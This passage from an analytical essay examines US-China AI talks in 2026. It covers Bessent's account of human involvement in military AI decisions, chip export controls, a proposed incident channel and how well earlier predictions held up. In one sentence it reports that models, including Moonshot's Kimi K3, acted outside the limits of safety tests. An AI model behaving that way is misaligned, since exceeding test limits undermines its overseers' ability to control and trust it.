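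Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments confirmed it, the agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

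But Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He first said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Many warships have guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. The first statement could rule out using these guns in automatic mode, while the second probably would not. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi agreed on, because an officer who approves a mission is involved in it even if the system later picks its own targets.

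The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It records only Xi's general call for coordination on AI safety and human control, which is compatible with what Bessent described but is not an agreement about weapons. Neither this account nor the account of Bessent's interview mentions the "minimum guardrails" that BigGo Finance reported, so the guardrails are too uncertain to count as an outcome.

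Since New York, Bessent has described particular mechanisms and agreements, while Chinese statements have usually stressed broad principles and the wider relationship. In September, however, both governments published nearly the same terms, so those texts are much better evidence of what the two sides have accepted than Bessent's description of Shenzhen.

### Chip controls and the pace of development

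The United States has kept its chip export controls throughout the talks. In October 2022 it banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. A year later it extended the ban to slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Trump relaxed part of the policy in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue.

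On Monday 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. It targeted both direct sales and chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can use remotely. Previously, a Chinese developer could rent computing power abroad without importing a restricted chip. Bessent confirmed that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, with a licence, and said that Chinese companies were ordering few of them because China was trying to develop its own.

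The US chip controls limit AI development in China, but Washington imposes them without getting any promise in return, so they are not mutual restraint. They could slow Chinese developers considerably, especially those that, like Moonshot, rely on overseas computing. Beijing would therefore have good reason to ask what it would gain by agreeing to another limit while the controls remained in force.

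The United States was also building a coalition on AI supply chains. On 16 November, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a new American agreement with nine countries (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Mao Ning replied that countries should not divide AI along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups. She added that Beijing and Washington were still in touch about the leaders' meeting, so neither the agreement nor the chip rules had ended that contact.

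Neither government has accepted a limit on how capable its models can become. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent's plans for the dialogue included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). After Shenzhen, he argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Chinese leaders speak more often about human control, but they have not publicly offered to slow their developers either.

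### How the predictions did

| Prediction | The record up to early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The governments agree easily on alerts | Both agreed in September to set up an incident channel | Supported |
| They agree easily on misuse by terrorists and criminals | Bessent announced a protocol in May, but neither side's AI terms in September mention it | Contradicted so far |
| They do little technical work together | Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods, but there is no public sign that it has begun | Untested |
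| They accept no limit on AI development | Neither has accepted one | Supported |
| They avoid naming a point at which AI becomes too dangerous | The September terms don't define a serious incident or a dangerous ability | Supported |
| Measures that need companies' help arrive late | The channel does not appear to be working, but the governments have not said what companies must supply | Untested |

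Alerts were easier to agree on than the alternatives, but still not easy. Officials had the same reasons to set up a channel when they met in Geneva in 2024, but they did not set one up. The two governments agreed to one only after Mythos and the hacking incidents that followed in July. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, among those that had acted outside the limits of a safety test by September. Either country might therefore have to send the first warning.

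The lack of a protocol on misuse is surprising, because neither government wants terrorists to have a powerful model. One possible reason is that a serious protocol would have to cover open-weight models, and so would restrict Chinese companies much more than American ones. Officials may also still be working on a protocol, or may expect the dialogue to deal with misuse.

It is too early to tell whether fear of helping a rival limits joint technical work, as predicted. The two governments did no such work between 2024 and 2026, but they hardly talked about AI at all in those years, so its absence does not show that fear was the reason. An exchange of testing methods would provide better evidence. The prediction would look wrong if American experts explained how they draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, but a discussion of general principles would fit it.

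We also can't yet blame companies for the delay over the channel, because governments must first appoint staff and define what counts as an incident. Private ownership would be a much better explanation if both governments had working offices and still heard about incidents months late, as American officials did with the false police tip in Philadelphia.

### Were the talks really about trade?

The prediction about alerts may have come true for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The Treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for economic policy prepared the September agreement, and the Chinese side counted their discussion of AI as part of the trade consultations. In the same week, the leaders extended a trade truce by two months and endorsed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. An incident channel requires little of either side, so each may have accepted it to make a trade summit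 look more productive.

This explanation fits the vague terms and the lack of visible progress since, but it explains the timing less well. Trump and Xi had also reached a trade truce in 2025 without starting a dialogue on AI, and American officials became interested in one only after Mythos. A communications agreement also followed a shock in 1962 and 1963. Trade seems to have been the occasion for the meetings, while fear of AI helped put the subject on the agenda.

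The leaders' relationship probably helped too. Wu describes Trump as remarkably warm towards Xi in Washington, a year after he escalated a trade war with China. A Chinese analyst she quotes thought the new working groups and crisis mechanisms were meant to make relations more durable than personal diplomacy alone could. Talks can otherwise end with a change of president, as the Geneva talks did within a year.

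Trade and friendship can explain why the two governments wanted to announce something, but the difference in what they would have to give up under each measure better explains why they announced a channel instead of a limit on AI. Still, the absence of limits is only weak evidence of their reasons, because cautious diplomats would probably have started with a hotline even without considering separability or relative gains.

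Future events could help distinguish between these explanations. If officials kept exchanging warnings about AI after the trade truce broke down, trade would look less important. Personal diplomacy would look less important if a new president kept the channel. If the channel opened only for summits, that would suggest it was mainly a gesture.

### The Miami summit and the limits of a short record

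Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their unfinished business is mainly trade, including the tariff cuts and the future of the truce. Neither government has announced an AI agreement to sign there. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip rules, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as threats to the improvement in relations.

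The record is very small, and even a success in Miami would add little to it. It covers about two and a half years, more than two of them without formal talks, and includes only one Chinese leader and two American presidents. The predictions are also less impressive than they would have been in 2023, because most of the talks' outcomes are already known. Officials may also have made agreements they haven't published, which would change the scores.

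The failure of the US and China to agree on limits is the result of their talks most likely to change. In 1965, two years after setting up the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union had no agreed limit on long-range missiles or on defences against them. They agreed to limit both in 1972, after satellites had made the limits easier to check.
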